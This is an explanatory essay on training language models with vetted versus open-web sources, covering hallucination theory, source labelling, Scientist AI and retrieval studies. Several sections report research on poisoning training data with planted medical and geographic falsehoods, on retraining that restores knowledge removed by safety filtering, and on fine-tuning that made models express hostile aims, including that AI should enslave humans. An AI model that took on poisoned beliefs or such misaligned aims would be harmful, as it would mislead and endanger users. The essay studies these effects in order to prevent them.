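Galactica showed that a model could learn a lot from a scientific library. It correctly answered 77.6% of the questions in PubMedQA, a test about medical research abstracts, and outperformed two larger general-purpose models of the time, OPT and BLOOM, on a broad collection of tasks.

Meta opened a public demonstration of Galactica on 15 November 2022 and withdrew it two days later. Heaven (2022), in *Why Meta's latest large language model survived only three days online*, reports that users found invented papers, some attributed to real scientists, and an encyclopaedia-style article about the history of bears in space. The model had learned from its training data what a scientific article looks like, and it could produce one on any subject, including subjects with no science behind them. Galactica was built before developers routinely trained chatbots to decline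 questions, and nobody trained a matching version on the open web, so its failure shows only that vetted text was not enough to prevent fabrication, not that it made the problem worse.

Microsoft's phi models tested the value of textbook-like data on a larger scale. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained on about ten trillion tokens. Much of the data was synthetic lessons and exercises, and the rest included filtered web pages, code and books. Phi-4 scored 56.1% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 50.6% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. On SimpleQA, which asks short questions about obscure facts, it scored 3.0 out of 100, compared with 39.4 for GPT-4o.

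The low score has several causes. Small models can store fewer facts, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, at the same size, scored only 5.4. Microsoft's researchers had also trained phi-4 to decline questions that it would probably get wrong, which lowered its score, and they considered the result better behaviour. (How scoring can reward guessing belongs with the methods for teaching models to express doubt.)

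Comparing Microsoft's own models shows the effect of the data more clearly. The researchers pretrained a model similar in size to the earlier phi-3-medium entirely on synthetic text. It scored 12.1 points higher than phi-3-medium on a coding test but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. When rewritten web pages replaced half of the synthetic text, the TriviaQA gap narrowed to 7.7 points. Synthetic lessons are good for teaching methods, but they leave out many of the incidental facts that web pages contain.

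Pleias accepts this trade-off. It trained two very small models, with 56 million and 321 million parameters, on SYNTH. By its own results, they were the best of their size on standard tests. SYNTH's 50,000 articles are less than 1% of the English Wikipedia, so on most subjects the models need retrieval or should answer "I don't know".

### Why true sentences can produce false answers

A false statement can be a very likely continuation even when all the training text is true. Suppose a vetted library contains ten thousand accurate biographies of chemists, nearly all of which begin with a year of birth. A user asks about a chemist who appears once, in a footnote. The model has learned that biographies of chemists usually begin with a birth year and which years are common, so it produces a plausible year that is probably wrong.

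Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put a number on this. They consider facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from other facts. Let s be the share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training data. For a pretrained model whose probabilities are well calibrated, the researchers prove that

error rate ≥ s − small correction terms

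If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training data, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once can be used to estimate how many similar facts are missing from the data, and a well-calibrated model assigns some probability to plausible answers about those missing facts. The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors, so vetting can't remove the limit. Vetting could even raise the share of facts that appear only once, since a smaller library repeats fewer facts. The limit doesn't apply to a model that abstains when it is unsure, but pretraining alone does little to encourage abstaining.

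A model can also fail to use a fact that it has learned. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to name the parents of celebrities and then the children of those parents. It named the parent 79% of the time but the child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. Web pages usually state these facts in the order of celebrity then parent, so the model learned them mainly in that order. Some statements also stop being true after the model has learned them, as when a respected medical society replaces a 2019 guideline that remains in the model's weights.

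### Fine-tuning on verified text

A developer who can't restrict pretraining might instead fine-tune the model on a smaller set of verified documents. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested this on three models of about seven billion parameters each and found that verified text was rarely the best choice.

The researchers asked the models for biographies, plots of books and films, and definitions of medical terms. They fine-tuned one version on Wikipedia text and another on the models' own answers, which they split into single claims, removing the doubtful ones with one of two filters. The external filter compared each claim with the Wikipedia article. The internal filter was a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true. The researchers treat the probe's output as a measure of what the model "believes".

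The table shows the percentage of claims that one of the models, Mistral, got right about people, works and terms that were not in the training set.

| What Mistral was fine-tuned on | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.6 | 13.6 | 34.6 |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9 | 34.4 | 56.8 |
| Wikipedia text, internal filter | 66.9 | 64.8 | 64.1 |
| Own answers, external filter | 69.5 | 67.5 | 60.9 |
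| Own answers, internal filter | 76.6 | 70.9 | 68.8 |

Fine-tuning on verified plot summaries made the other two models, Llama 2 and Gemma, less accurate than they were without it. Llama 2 fell from 47.4% to 25.8% correct. Earlier work on short questions suggests why. If a developer trains a model to state facts it hasn't already learned, the model may go on stating things it hasn't learned when nobody has supplied the answer.

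Much of the apparent gain over the original model comes from saying less. The original Mistral model's biographies averaged 63 claims, while the best fine-tuned version made about 10 and declined to answer 29% of the time. The researchers controlled the length of the training texts across the fine-tuned versions, which makes the comparison between verified text and the model's own answers fairer. They counted a claim as correct only if the Wikipedia article supported it, which penalises true claims that the article omits.

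The result still depends on verified documents, because the researchers used them to train the probe. It suggests that these documents can help a developer find out which facts the model has already learned, while retrieval can supply new ones.

### What misinformation in the training data does

The best evidence for vetting pretraining data comes from medicine. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues replaced a tiny part of the Pile, a public training dataset, with false medical text and trained models on it. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens, or one million in 100 billion, led to 4.8% more harmful content, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, reports that standard medical benchmarks did not detect the affected models.

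The false text concerned a particular medical topic and made up far more than 0.001% of the training text on that topic, which makes the result less surprising. The experiment used deliberate misinformation, so it doesn't measure how much harm the ordinary mixture of errors on the web does. The 4.8% increase in harmful content is modest, but worrying given how little text caused it.

Keeping false medical text out of a vetted corpus is worthwhile, but the filter has to be extremely good. If 1% of a collection were misinformation and a filter removed 99.9% of that misinformation, about 0.001% of the collection would still be misinformation. A developer can also check the model's output. NYU Langone reports that its team's checker, which compares a model's statements with a database of established medical relationships, caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation. That figure doesn't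 account for false alarms, which matter just as much for a system that has to answer patients' questions.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, show that developers can miss a good deal when they test for a learned falsehood in the usual way, by asking about it directly. They took eight pretrained models and trained them further on text similar to their pretraining data, but with false statements about capital cities, such as that the capital of France is Berlin. For comparison, they trained the same models on matching true statements.

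They then used the models' knowledge in a game. A simple program must pick a country's capital from eight cards, each naming a city. It sends the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and picks the card that best fits the answers. The program never changes, so any difference in its choices comes from the model.

When asked directly, the models trained on false statements preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. In the game, their answers led to the false capital in only 2.7% to 21.3% of rounds, which was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more than for the models trained on true statements. Their answers also led to unrelated cities more often. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy in the game was 61.7% after training on false statements and 88.1% after training on true ones, and the false capital accounted for less than half of that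 difference.

The opposite mismatch is more troubling for anyone who relies on fact-checking a model. After a smaller amount of false training, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 rounds in which a correct choice changed to the false one. A test that records only which answer ranks first doesn't show that the model's preference for the true answer had become much weaker.

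Later training on the truth did not always repair the damage. In one experiment, where false statements had replaced the true ones, corrected models preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but their accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from picking a card at random. Models that received the same correction but no false training reached 88.4%. These results came from three runs with one kind of model. Most of the ability survived when the false statements had appeared beside the true ones, which is closer to how the web looks, with accuracy of 82.7% after correction.

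Tian and Rizoiu also studied a false claim that people had actually spread. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people over fire-related matters, and had charged 24 of them for allegedly lighting fires on purpose. After models were trained on the posts, 15 of their 36 answers about the fires contained claims of arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 gave the number 183. Others repeated the story with a different number, such as a briefing that mentioned 13 arrests.

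The researchers then varied the number and the wording separately. Passages with the correct figure of 24 but the phrase "arrests for arson" led to the false claim in 58.3% of answers. Passages with the inflated figure but accurate wording about charges never led to it. An editor who checked only the numbers would have approved the more misleading passage. The experiment tested only one claim and one kind of model, but reputable articles often give a correct figure and slightly misdescribe what it means, so the problem isn't limited to Facebook.

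Narrow training can weaken a model's broader knowledge even when the text is true. The researchers tested Qwen3.5-9B on broad academic knowledge after training it on statements about capitals. The version trained on false statements scored 4.4 points below the original model, but only 0.3 points below the version trained on true ones. Nearly all of the loss came from the additional training itself, which made the model forget other things.

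### Does cleaner text make a model safer?

Some developers filter training data to keep a model from learning how to do serious harm. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this works by pretraining several models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filter targeted text related to biological threats. It flagged documents that contained certain terms, and in one version a classifier then cleared the harmless ones. The strictest version removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

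The filtered models knew much less about the targeted subjects, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also tested whether retraining could restore the knowledge, which matters more because anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, while safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, where chance is 25%, so the researchers removed questions that models could guess without reading them.

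This is good evidence for filtering, but not for restricting a model to reputable sources. The filter selected text by subject, and much of the text it targeted was sound biology. The collection used to define the target consists largely of scientific papers, which a library of peer-reviewed journals would include. Safety in this sense requires leaving out some true and reputable material.

Retrieval weakens the protection as well. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it about as well as unfiltered ones did. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous material prevented this, but no combination they tried withstood both retraining and supplied passages. The ability to use supplied passages can help a company that runs its own model. The company could leave hazardous knowledge out of the weights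 and let only trusted researchers retrieve it from a restricted library.

Filtering is less effective at changing how a model behaves. A model can produce abusive language without knowing rare facts, for example, and it has to learn what abuse is to recognise it. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) removed the most toxic text from the Pile, about 9% of the data, before pretraining. Their summary score for producing toxic text fell by 18.1% and the score for recognising it fell by 1.0%, which was a worthwhile trade-off in that experiment.

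In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a stronger case for keeping some toxic text. They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, on clean web text plus posts from the forum 4chan, which made up as much as 25% of the total. They kept the amount of clean text the same, so the toxic posts didn't displace any of it.

Their explanation concerns how a model represents concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has independent directions in its internal activity, so some of them must overlap. The researchers measure the overlap of concept i as

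Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other concepts j

Here vᵢ is the unit vector that represents concept i. A value near 0 means the concept barely overlaps with any other, and a value of 1 means it shares a direction with at least one other. In a toy model, a concept overlapped less with others as more examples of it appeared in the training data. If the same is true of toxicity, a developer can suppress it in a model trained on plenty of toxic text without disturbing much else.

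The results fit this idea. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 100, the model trained with 10% toxic data initially scored 49.5 and the clean model 41.4. Li and colleagues then adjusted both models' internal activity while the models generated text, to reduce toxicity. A weak adjustment lowered the toxic-data model's score to 16.3 but the clean model's only to 36.3, with little damage to either model's general ability to predict text. Fine-tuning on another AI model's preferences between answers had a similar but smaller effect, with final scores of 27.5 and 38.9. With more than 10% toxic data, the benefit shrank.

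These results don't justify training on misinformation. The toxic posts were useful as examples of a kind of language that the developers later suppressed, and a false claim about a drug isn't useful in the same way. The models were also tiny by present standards. The benefit depends on the later suppression, so a developer who adds 4chan and skips that step gets a more toxic model. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering may work for precise knowledge that only a few documents contain, but not for general tendencies that a model can pick up from almost any text. This is a sensible way to reconcile the two sets of results.

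Bad text is more dangerous in fine-tuning, where a few thousand examples can change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. The model then gave harmful or hostile replies to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, including statements that AI should enslave humans. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, meaning that they expressed harmful aims or attitudes.

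These sets consisted almost entirely of bad advice, so the experiments don't show what a few wrong answers would do, or what the same advice would do if it were scattered through trillions of tokens in pretraining. The damage may also be easy to reverse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour. Still, the case for vetting fine-tuning data is strong, because experts can check a few thousand examples but not a whole pretraining collection.

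Betley and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment in which the user asked for the insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, but the model did not become hostile. The model learned from the reason given for the bad example as well as from the example itself, so developers might be able to label unreliable text instead of removing it.

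## Can a model learn from all sources and keep track of who said what?

Source labelling is the main alternative to excluding unreliable text. The developer keeps the journals, the forums and the private clinic's sales page in the training data, but marks who said what. Ideally, the model then learns that the clinic says its stem cell treatment works, without learning that the treatment works. It would also keep the everyday knowledge that a model loses when trained only on vetted text.

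### Why keep an unreliable source at all?

Suppose that X is the claim that a certain drug lowers blood pressure, and that a reader starts out thinking X has a probability of 0.5. Source A is a careful journal. It would assert X with probability 0.9 if X were true and 0.2 if X were false. Once A does assert X, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

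P(X | A asserts X) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

Source B is someone on a forum, who would assert X with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.5 if it were false. B would say much the same thing either way, so B's word counts for little. If B formed this opinion independently of A, the probability rises slightly:

P(X | A and B assert X) = (0.45 × 0.6) / (0.45 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.5) = 0.27 / 0.32 ≈ 0.84

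If B merely copied A, the post adds no evidence and the probability stays at 0.82.

The forum post could be made harmless without deleting it, and so can the clinic's sales page. If the clinic would be equally likely to advertise its treatment whether or not it worked, the advertisement is no evidence either way. Deleting the page would lose other information, such as the price and what the procedure involves. It would also lose any admission that the treatment fails for some patients, which would be strong evidence because the clinic has no motive to invent it.

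However, the calculation requires knowing how reliable the sources are and whether they are independent. If A would in fact assert X 80% of the time when X was false, the first answer should have been 0.53 instead of 0.82. If ten forum users copy the claim from A, the probability should stay at 0.82, but a reader who treats them as independent sources like B will get 0.97. Schuster and colleagues found that language models tend to make this second error when shown the same table twice.

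An allowlist is simpler, because its designers only have to decide which sources to admit. If sources are labelled instead, the model has to infer from the labels and the text how reliable each source is and which sources copy from others.

### Web addresses as labels

The easiest source label to get is a web address, because collections of web text usually record where each page came from. Ordinary pretraining discards this information, so a joke about Apple's Tim Cook no longer cooking and a biography of him both appear without a source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) tests a method called MeCo that puts the information back.

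For the first 90% of training, MeCo puts the website's address before each document, and the model learns to predict the document but not the address. For the last 10%, MeCo leaves the addresses out so that the model also works when people type a question without one. This last phase is essential, because a model trained with addresses throughout averaged 50.3 on ten standard tests when used without them, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model.

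With the last phase included, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7 after training on 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, hence the claim that MeCo needs 33% less data. The method also helped models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters and worked on three collections of web text.

A gain of one point is modest, and the researchers could afford only one training run per experiment, although they estimate that results would vary little between runs. More importantly, most of the ten tests measure general knowledge and common sense. TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions, is the most relevant here. The score on it rose from 35.2 to 38.5, but an ordinary model with more training data reached 37.8. None of the tests measured whether the model was less likely to repeat a false claim from a low-quality website in its training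 data.

The model did learn to associate addresses with kinds of text. On a test of common-sense questions, it scored 60.9 when the address of the trivia site Fact Monster came before the question, 53.6 with the address of the forum 4chan, and 54.7 with no address. Wikipedia's address made the text it generated freely less toxic. A developer could use this by silently adding a respectable address to every question. But a trivia site is full of short factual questions and answers, so the higher score may come from the familiar format as much as from any learned association between the site and trustworthiness.

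To find out what the labels contribute, Gao and colleagues replaced them with others and trained the model again.

| Label before each document | Average on ten tests |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Address of the site | 56.7 |
| Full address of the page | 56.8 |
| Only the ending, such as .org | 56.2 |
| A random string for each site | 56.7 |
| A topic chosen by another model | 56.6 |

Random strings worked as well as real addresses as labels, so the word "wikipedia" in a label didn't itself help the model. The researchers conclude that the labels help mainly by grouping related documents together. Labels that gave only a topic did almost as well, so the gain doesn't depend on identifying the source.

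The labels could still convey credibility. A random string still identifies its site, and a model could learn from the documents which strings belong to useful sites. Gao and colleagues leave this possibility open, but they also suggest that the labels may simply help the model group what it reads, without helping it learn which groups are good.

The final phase is also a problem for keeping track of sources. It contains 16 billion tokens in which journals and forums are again unlabeled, so the model can learn a forum's claims there as it would in ordinary training.

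### Can a random label come to mean "reliable"?

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tested the possibility that MeCo leaves open. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia, an openly available model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about famous people whose names they had replaced with random aliases. In a typical training example, the question was what "xyz" did and the answer was "Queen".

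Other examples, which the researchers called definitions, stated who each alias was, for instance that xyz was Cleopatra. Every definition began with one of two tags, each a random string of six characters. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers elsewhere in the training data, while those with the unreliable tag never did. An unreliable definition might say that an alias was Socrates, for example, when the answers described somebody else. The tags had no meaning beforehand, so the model could learn only from this training to treat them differently.

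In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but gave it no questions or answers about them. In later tests, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when the definitions had carried the reliable tag. It had absorbed those definitions more fully, although nothing in the second stage rewarded it for doing so. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

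The researchers describe the differences as small but significant, based on 20 repetitions. The effect first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones, which is encouraging for models of today's size. But the data was artificial, and the researchers list testing on real language models' training data as future work.

The second stage also included definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with this new tag than on those with the reliable one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model had learned to trust the reliable tag. If the same happened with real websites, a model would trust a new site more than one with a perfect record. The researchers can't explain the result. When they combined the two stages into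 one, the model did better on definitions with the reliable tag.

A model can also rely too heavily on labels. In another version, the reliable tag marked true definitions for only 95% of its aliases, and the unreliable tag marked false definitions for only 95% of its aliases. The model then absorbed the few false definitions with the reliable tag more than the few true definitions with the unreliable tag, even though the answers in the training data contradicted those false definitions and supported the true ones. Liao and Cao saw a similar effect when a respected masthead outweighed the warning signs in an article.

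Krasheninnikov and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal activity as it answered a question about an alias, which tag the alias's definition had carried. The classifier failed with the usual word order but succeeded when the alias came before the tag. The failure is only weak evidence that the model kept no record of the tag. Still, the tag may have affected how strongly the model learned a statement without leaving a record that the model could use later. Such a model might be less inclined to repeat what it read on 4chan, but it couldn't tell a user that a claim came from there.

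Their best-supported explanation is consistent with this and concerns the direction in which each training example moves the model's weights. After the first stage, a new definition with the reliable tag moved them in a direction closer to the one that would improve answers about that alias. The change from a definition with the unreliable tag was less well aligned with that direction, so the model could learn to reproduce the sentence without learning to use it. It remains unclear why training produces this difference.

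In this experiment, a reliable source is one that agrees with the rest of the training data. On the open web, that data includes popular myths. The researchers warn that conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could support one another, making the sites that repeat them look reliable. They suggest giving the model carefully checked data as an example of a reliable source. Labelling would then still need a vetted corpus, though a much smaller one than would be needed to supply all of a model's knowledge.

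### Separate records for facts and for claims

LawZero, a non-profit research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes to build the distinction between a claim and a fact into the training data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design called Scientist AI, which estimates the probability that a statement is true instead of continuing a text as a person might. Before training begins, a step called contextualization turns all the source material into two kinds of record.

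A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. A communication act records what a named person or organisation said, where and when. In one of the paper's examples, the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. This record is true because the society did state it, and it doesn't commit the system to any claim about the Earth. Most material, including scientific theories, would be recorded as communication acts by default, so the system wouldn't have to accept the current consensus as fact.

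A model that learned only from such records would become good at predicting what people say. The design therefore adds a hidden variable, which the model never observes directly and has to infer. Whenever a source asserts X, the system must consider "X is true" as one possible explanation for the assertion. A component called the Explainer proposes relevant hidden statements, and the main model, the Predictor, estimates the probability of each.

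The blood pressure example had the same structure. The reader observed only that A and B asserted X, and inferred how likely X was. Scientist AI would attempt this for an enormous number of statements at once, and it would have to learn how reliable the sources are along the way. Its target is the probability that Bayes' rule would give:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here y is the statement in question, x is the context, Dₙ is the collection of n records, P₀ is the prior (the probabilities before seeing any records) and Pₙ is the posterior (the probabilities after seeing them). A user could ask how likely the clinic is to say that its treatment works, or how likely the treatment is to work, and the two answers could differ greatly. Existing models can often identify a poor source but still use its claim. In this design, the training objective would penalise an answer that gave the claim too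 much weight.

Bengio and colleagues argue that the model would treat the hidden variable as the truth of X, rather than something else such as how popular X is, because facts give more compact explanations. If a compound has a certain property, that one fact accounts for a laboratory measurement, a journal article and a remark in a lecture. Without it, the model would need a separate explanation for each. They also expect a wrong interpretation to fit some of the records but conflict with others.

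This is plausible where measurements are plentiful. It is less convincing where most of the evidence comes from people repeating one another, because a shared mistake is also a compact explanation. In the spring of 2020, many official statements that COVID-19 was not airborne went back to the same few authorities. A system would have needed to trace the statements to those authorities, or have direct evidence of how the virus spread, to avoid counting them as independent support.

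### The objection about contested claims

Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that their method takes sides in philosophy. Anyone who gives "torture is wrong" a probability of being true has to assume that moral statements can be true or false, which some philosophers deny, and anyone who refuses to give it one has to assume that those philosophers are right.

They reply that the record would show only that a certain person said "torture is wrong". Everyone can agree on whether the person said it, even if they disagree about morality. The method would treat "Red is the best color" the same way, since it looks like a claim about the world but expresses a preference. They don't promise that the system would arrive at moral truth, and they say their argument for its accuracy covers only statements that are definitely true or false.

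The reply works for storing what people say, but it doesn't settle how to answer a user who asks whether the law should allow doctors to help terminally ill patients die. The system could report who holds which view and estimate the effects of existing laws, and that may be the best answer. But it would first have to identify the question as partly about values, and somebody has to build in that ability.

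The line between facts and claims also leaves room for editorial judgement. The paper gives the Earth orbiting the Sun as an example of a verified fact, and it allows the designers of the conversion step to label some other scientific statements the same way. Most statements in a medical textbook are neither measurements nor proofs, so by default they would count as claims made by the textbook's authors. If the designers labelled too many of them as facts, the system would lose its protection against errors in reputable sources, because it would have no basis for discounting those statements. So the designers would still need to vet what goes in, but they would be vetting individual statements instead of whole publishers.

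### What the proposal assumes

The paper sets out what contextualization must achieve but gives no algorithm for it and leaves most of the empirical testing to future work. Converting trillions of tokens would presumably require another language model to identify who is speaking and what they are claiming, and that model would make mistakes. Bengio and colleagues expect such mistakes to be rare and recommend abstaining more often where the data looks doubtful.

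Several central steps are assumptions supported by informal arguments. One is that hidden facts will play the main part in the explanations the system finds. Another is that the system will interpret "X is true" as a human reader would, even on subjects where its data contains hardly any direct observations. The researchers propose checking this by rephrasing and translating a question, and by comparing answers about a claim with answers about what people say.

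The promise most relevant to candour about doubt concerns what the paper calls epistemic caution. A prediction fails this standard when the system is much more confident than the evidence warrants. For a chosen margin ρ, one kind of failure is

Q(y | x) > 1 − ρ/2 while Pₙ(y | x) < 1 − ρ

where Q is the system's own estimate. With ρ = 0.1, this means claiming more than 95% confidence when the correct calculation gives less than 90%. The definition treats overconfidence that a statement is false in the same way. The researchers prove that such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues. However, the proof takes only a few lines because it assumes that the system's estimates approach the correct ones, which is the hard part. It doesn't say how much computing power a given level of caution would take, and after any finite amount of training some overconfident answers may remain.

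Bengio and colleagues call a system "honest" if it reports what its prior and its records imply, without shading the answer to please anyone. Such a system can calculate correctly and still be wrong if it has too few records or a bad prior. They also require that nobody has chosen the data to steer the system. Labelling gives some protection against planted medical falsehoods, since a planted article would count only as evidence that somebody wrote it. It gives much less protection if an attacker can plant articles under many names or corrupt the conversion step.

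The design is also expensive to adopt because the Predictor is not meant to start from an existing language model. Bengio and colleagues suggest a cheaper experiment, in which researchers fine-tune an existing model on contextualized records with the new objective. Such a model would already have learned a great deal from unlabelled text, but comparing it with the original could show whether the records make its answers more accurate.

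## Are answers from a vetted library better than answers from the open web?

Source labelling is still largely untested, so designers who want reputable sources usually control what an ordinary model retrieves. This clearly helps compared with letting the model answer from memory. The comparison with web search is much closer, because a library that leaves out bad pages also leaves out many useful ones.

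### From question to answer, and where it goes wrong

With a closed library, the system searches a fixed collection of approved documents. Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, built one from two German guidelines, on stroke and on narrowing of the carotid arteries in the neck. Software cut the guidelines into 770 passages of up to 1,024 characters. An embedding model then turned each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and did the same for each question. The system compared the vectors using cosine similarity:

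similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Here q is the question's vector and p is a passage's. A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common. The system gave the five closest passages to a language model, which wrote an answer from them.

With an allowlist, the model runs a live search of approved websites instead of using a fixed collection. Software enforces a hard allowlist, while a soft one relies on the model following an instruction.

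A closed library may not contain the answer, and a hard allowlist blocks it if it appears only on an unlisted site. With a soft allowlist, the model rarely runs out of material, but it may fall back on a poor page.

Even when the library contains the answer, the search may miss it. Vach and colleagues asked four models 85 questions about the guidelines, and two specialists rated the answers. GPT-4o-mini answered 57.6% correctly with retrieval and 20.0% without it. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 70.6%. The researchers traced 40 of the four models' 50 wrong answers to retrieval. For example, the search confused passages about stents with passages about surgery to clear the artery, and some tables became unreadable when software extracted them from the PDF.

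In another eight cases, the model had suitable passages but misread them or made claims they didn't support. One of these errors was about the age limits for an operation that removes part of the skull. The remaining two wrong answers came from badly phrased questions. These models date from 2024, and newer ones probably misread less, but they still can't use passages that the search doesn't return.

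The choice of search method matters a good deal. Vach and colleagues had a model write 384 questions, each from one passage, and checked how often each search method returned that passage in its top five results. BM25, an older method that matches keywords, did so 82.0% of the time. The best embedding model did so 78.4% of the time, which was not significantly different, and the worst embedding model 34.1%. The questions may have favoured keyword matching, since a model that writes a question from a passage is likely to reuse its words.

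A model restricted to a library can also answer from what it learned in training. Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, saw this in ten German chatbots for people with rheumatic diseases. Each chatbot searched only the guideline for one disease and had instructions to follow it strictly, but some answers still drew on the model's training. Those answers were clinically appropriate, but a patient could not have found the advice in the guideline.

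The same chatbots declined 263 of 6,291 questions. A rheumatologist who reviewed these cases found that the guideline contained answers to 45 of them, so either the search had not retrieved the passage or the model had failed to use it. The library lacked answers to the other 218.

### A test before Iceland's EU referendum

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared a vetted library with web search for Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers the public's questions about the European Union. The government funds the service but does not control its content. Iceland was preparing for a referendum on 29 August 2026 on whether to resume talks about joining the EU, and the researchers wanted to know how well an AI version of the service would work before the public used it.

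The library contained about 670 articles that experts had written for the service between 2011 and 2013. Nobody had updated them since. In web mode, a Gemini model ran its own searches and chose which pages to use. Its prompt included a list of trusted sites and an instruction to avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan pages, so the web version had a soft allowlist.

The researchers also used Gemini to write 287 questions based on the referendum debate, covering policy, history, common misconceptions and comparisons with countries such as Norway. The system answered every question in both modes. Five paid reviewers, all social science students with a background in European affairs, completed 551 evaluations of 449 answers. They scored each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria and separately flagged any cited source they considered unfit.

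| Measure | Library | Web |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |
| Evaluations in which the answer addressed the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| *Of those that addressed it:* accurate | 89% | 85% |
| *Of those that addressed it:* relevant sources | 78% | 65% |
| *Of those that addressed it:* publishable with minor edits | 87% | 72% |

The percentages of flagged sources are not comparable between the web and the library, because the reviewers applied different criteria to each. They could flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant, but a library article only as outdated, since editors had already approved it. Of the 110 flags on web sources, 87 were for untrustworthiness. In written comments, the reviewers most often objected to partisan outlets, opinion pieces and second-hand reports where a primary source existed. They flagged only about 10% of the web citations,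 but because an answer cited nearly six sources on average, more than a third of the answers had at least one flagged source.

The library's main weakness was coverage. Reviewers assessed both versions of the answer for 179 questions. Only the web version addressed the question in 82 cases, and only the library version did in eight. When a library answer failed to address the question, it nearly always included a statement that the service's material was insufficient. Einarsson and colleagues point out that this is close to what a public service should do, even though their scoring counts it as a failure. The statement is also suitably candid, because it acknowledges a gap in the library without implying that nobody knows the answer.

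Among answers that addressed the question, the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Library answers had significantly more relevant sources and needed less editing. However, these comparisons involve different sets of questions, because the library could be used to answer only questions its articles covered. Those questions may have been easier than ones about the current debate.

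An editor who read the web answers carefully would probably catch some of those with bad sources, but would have to check the sources to catch the rest. Reviewers considered only 47% of the answers with a flagged source publishable, compared with 81% of the others. The flagged answers also scored lower on reading well in Icelandic (73%, compared with 83%) and on being free of hallucinations (84%, compared with 92%). Neither of these two differences was significant, but a study of this size could easily miss a modest one. The researchers' conclusion that fluency and relevance to the question gave no sign of a bad source is therefore a little too strong.

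Other limits make the exact figures uncertain. The library had not been updated for 13 years, so a maintained one would surely have covered more. Reviewers could see which mode had produced each answer. Only 82 of the 449 answers had more than one reviewer, and two reviewers independently flagged a source in just six of those, so most flags are one student's opinion. The researchers also acknowledge that people who study the EU may favour membership. That could have influenced the flags, since the most-flagged outlets included some with nationalist audiences, although reviewers were told to judge editorial standards and not political positions.

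### Why an instruction to prefer good sites isn't enough

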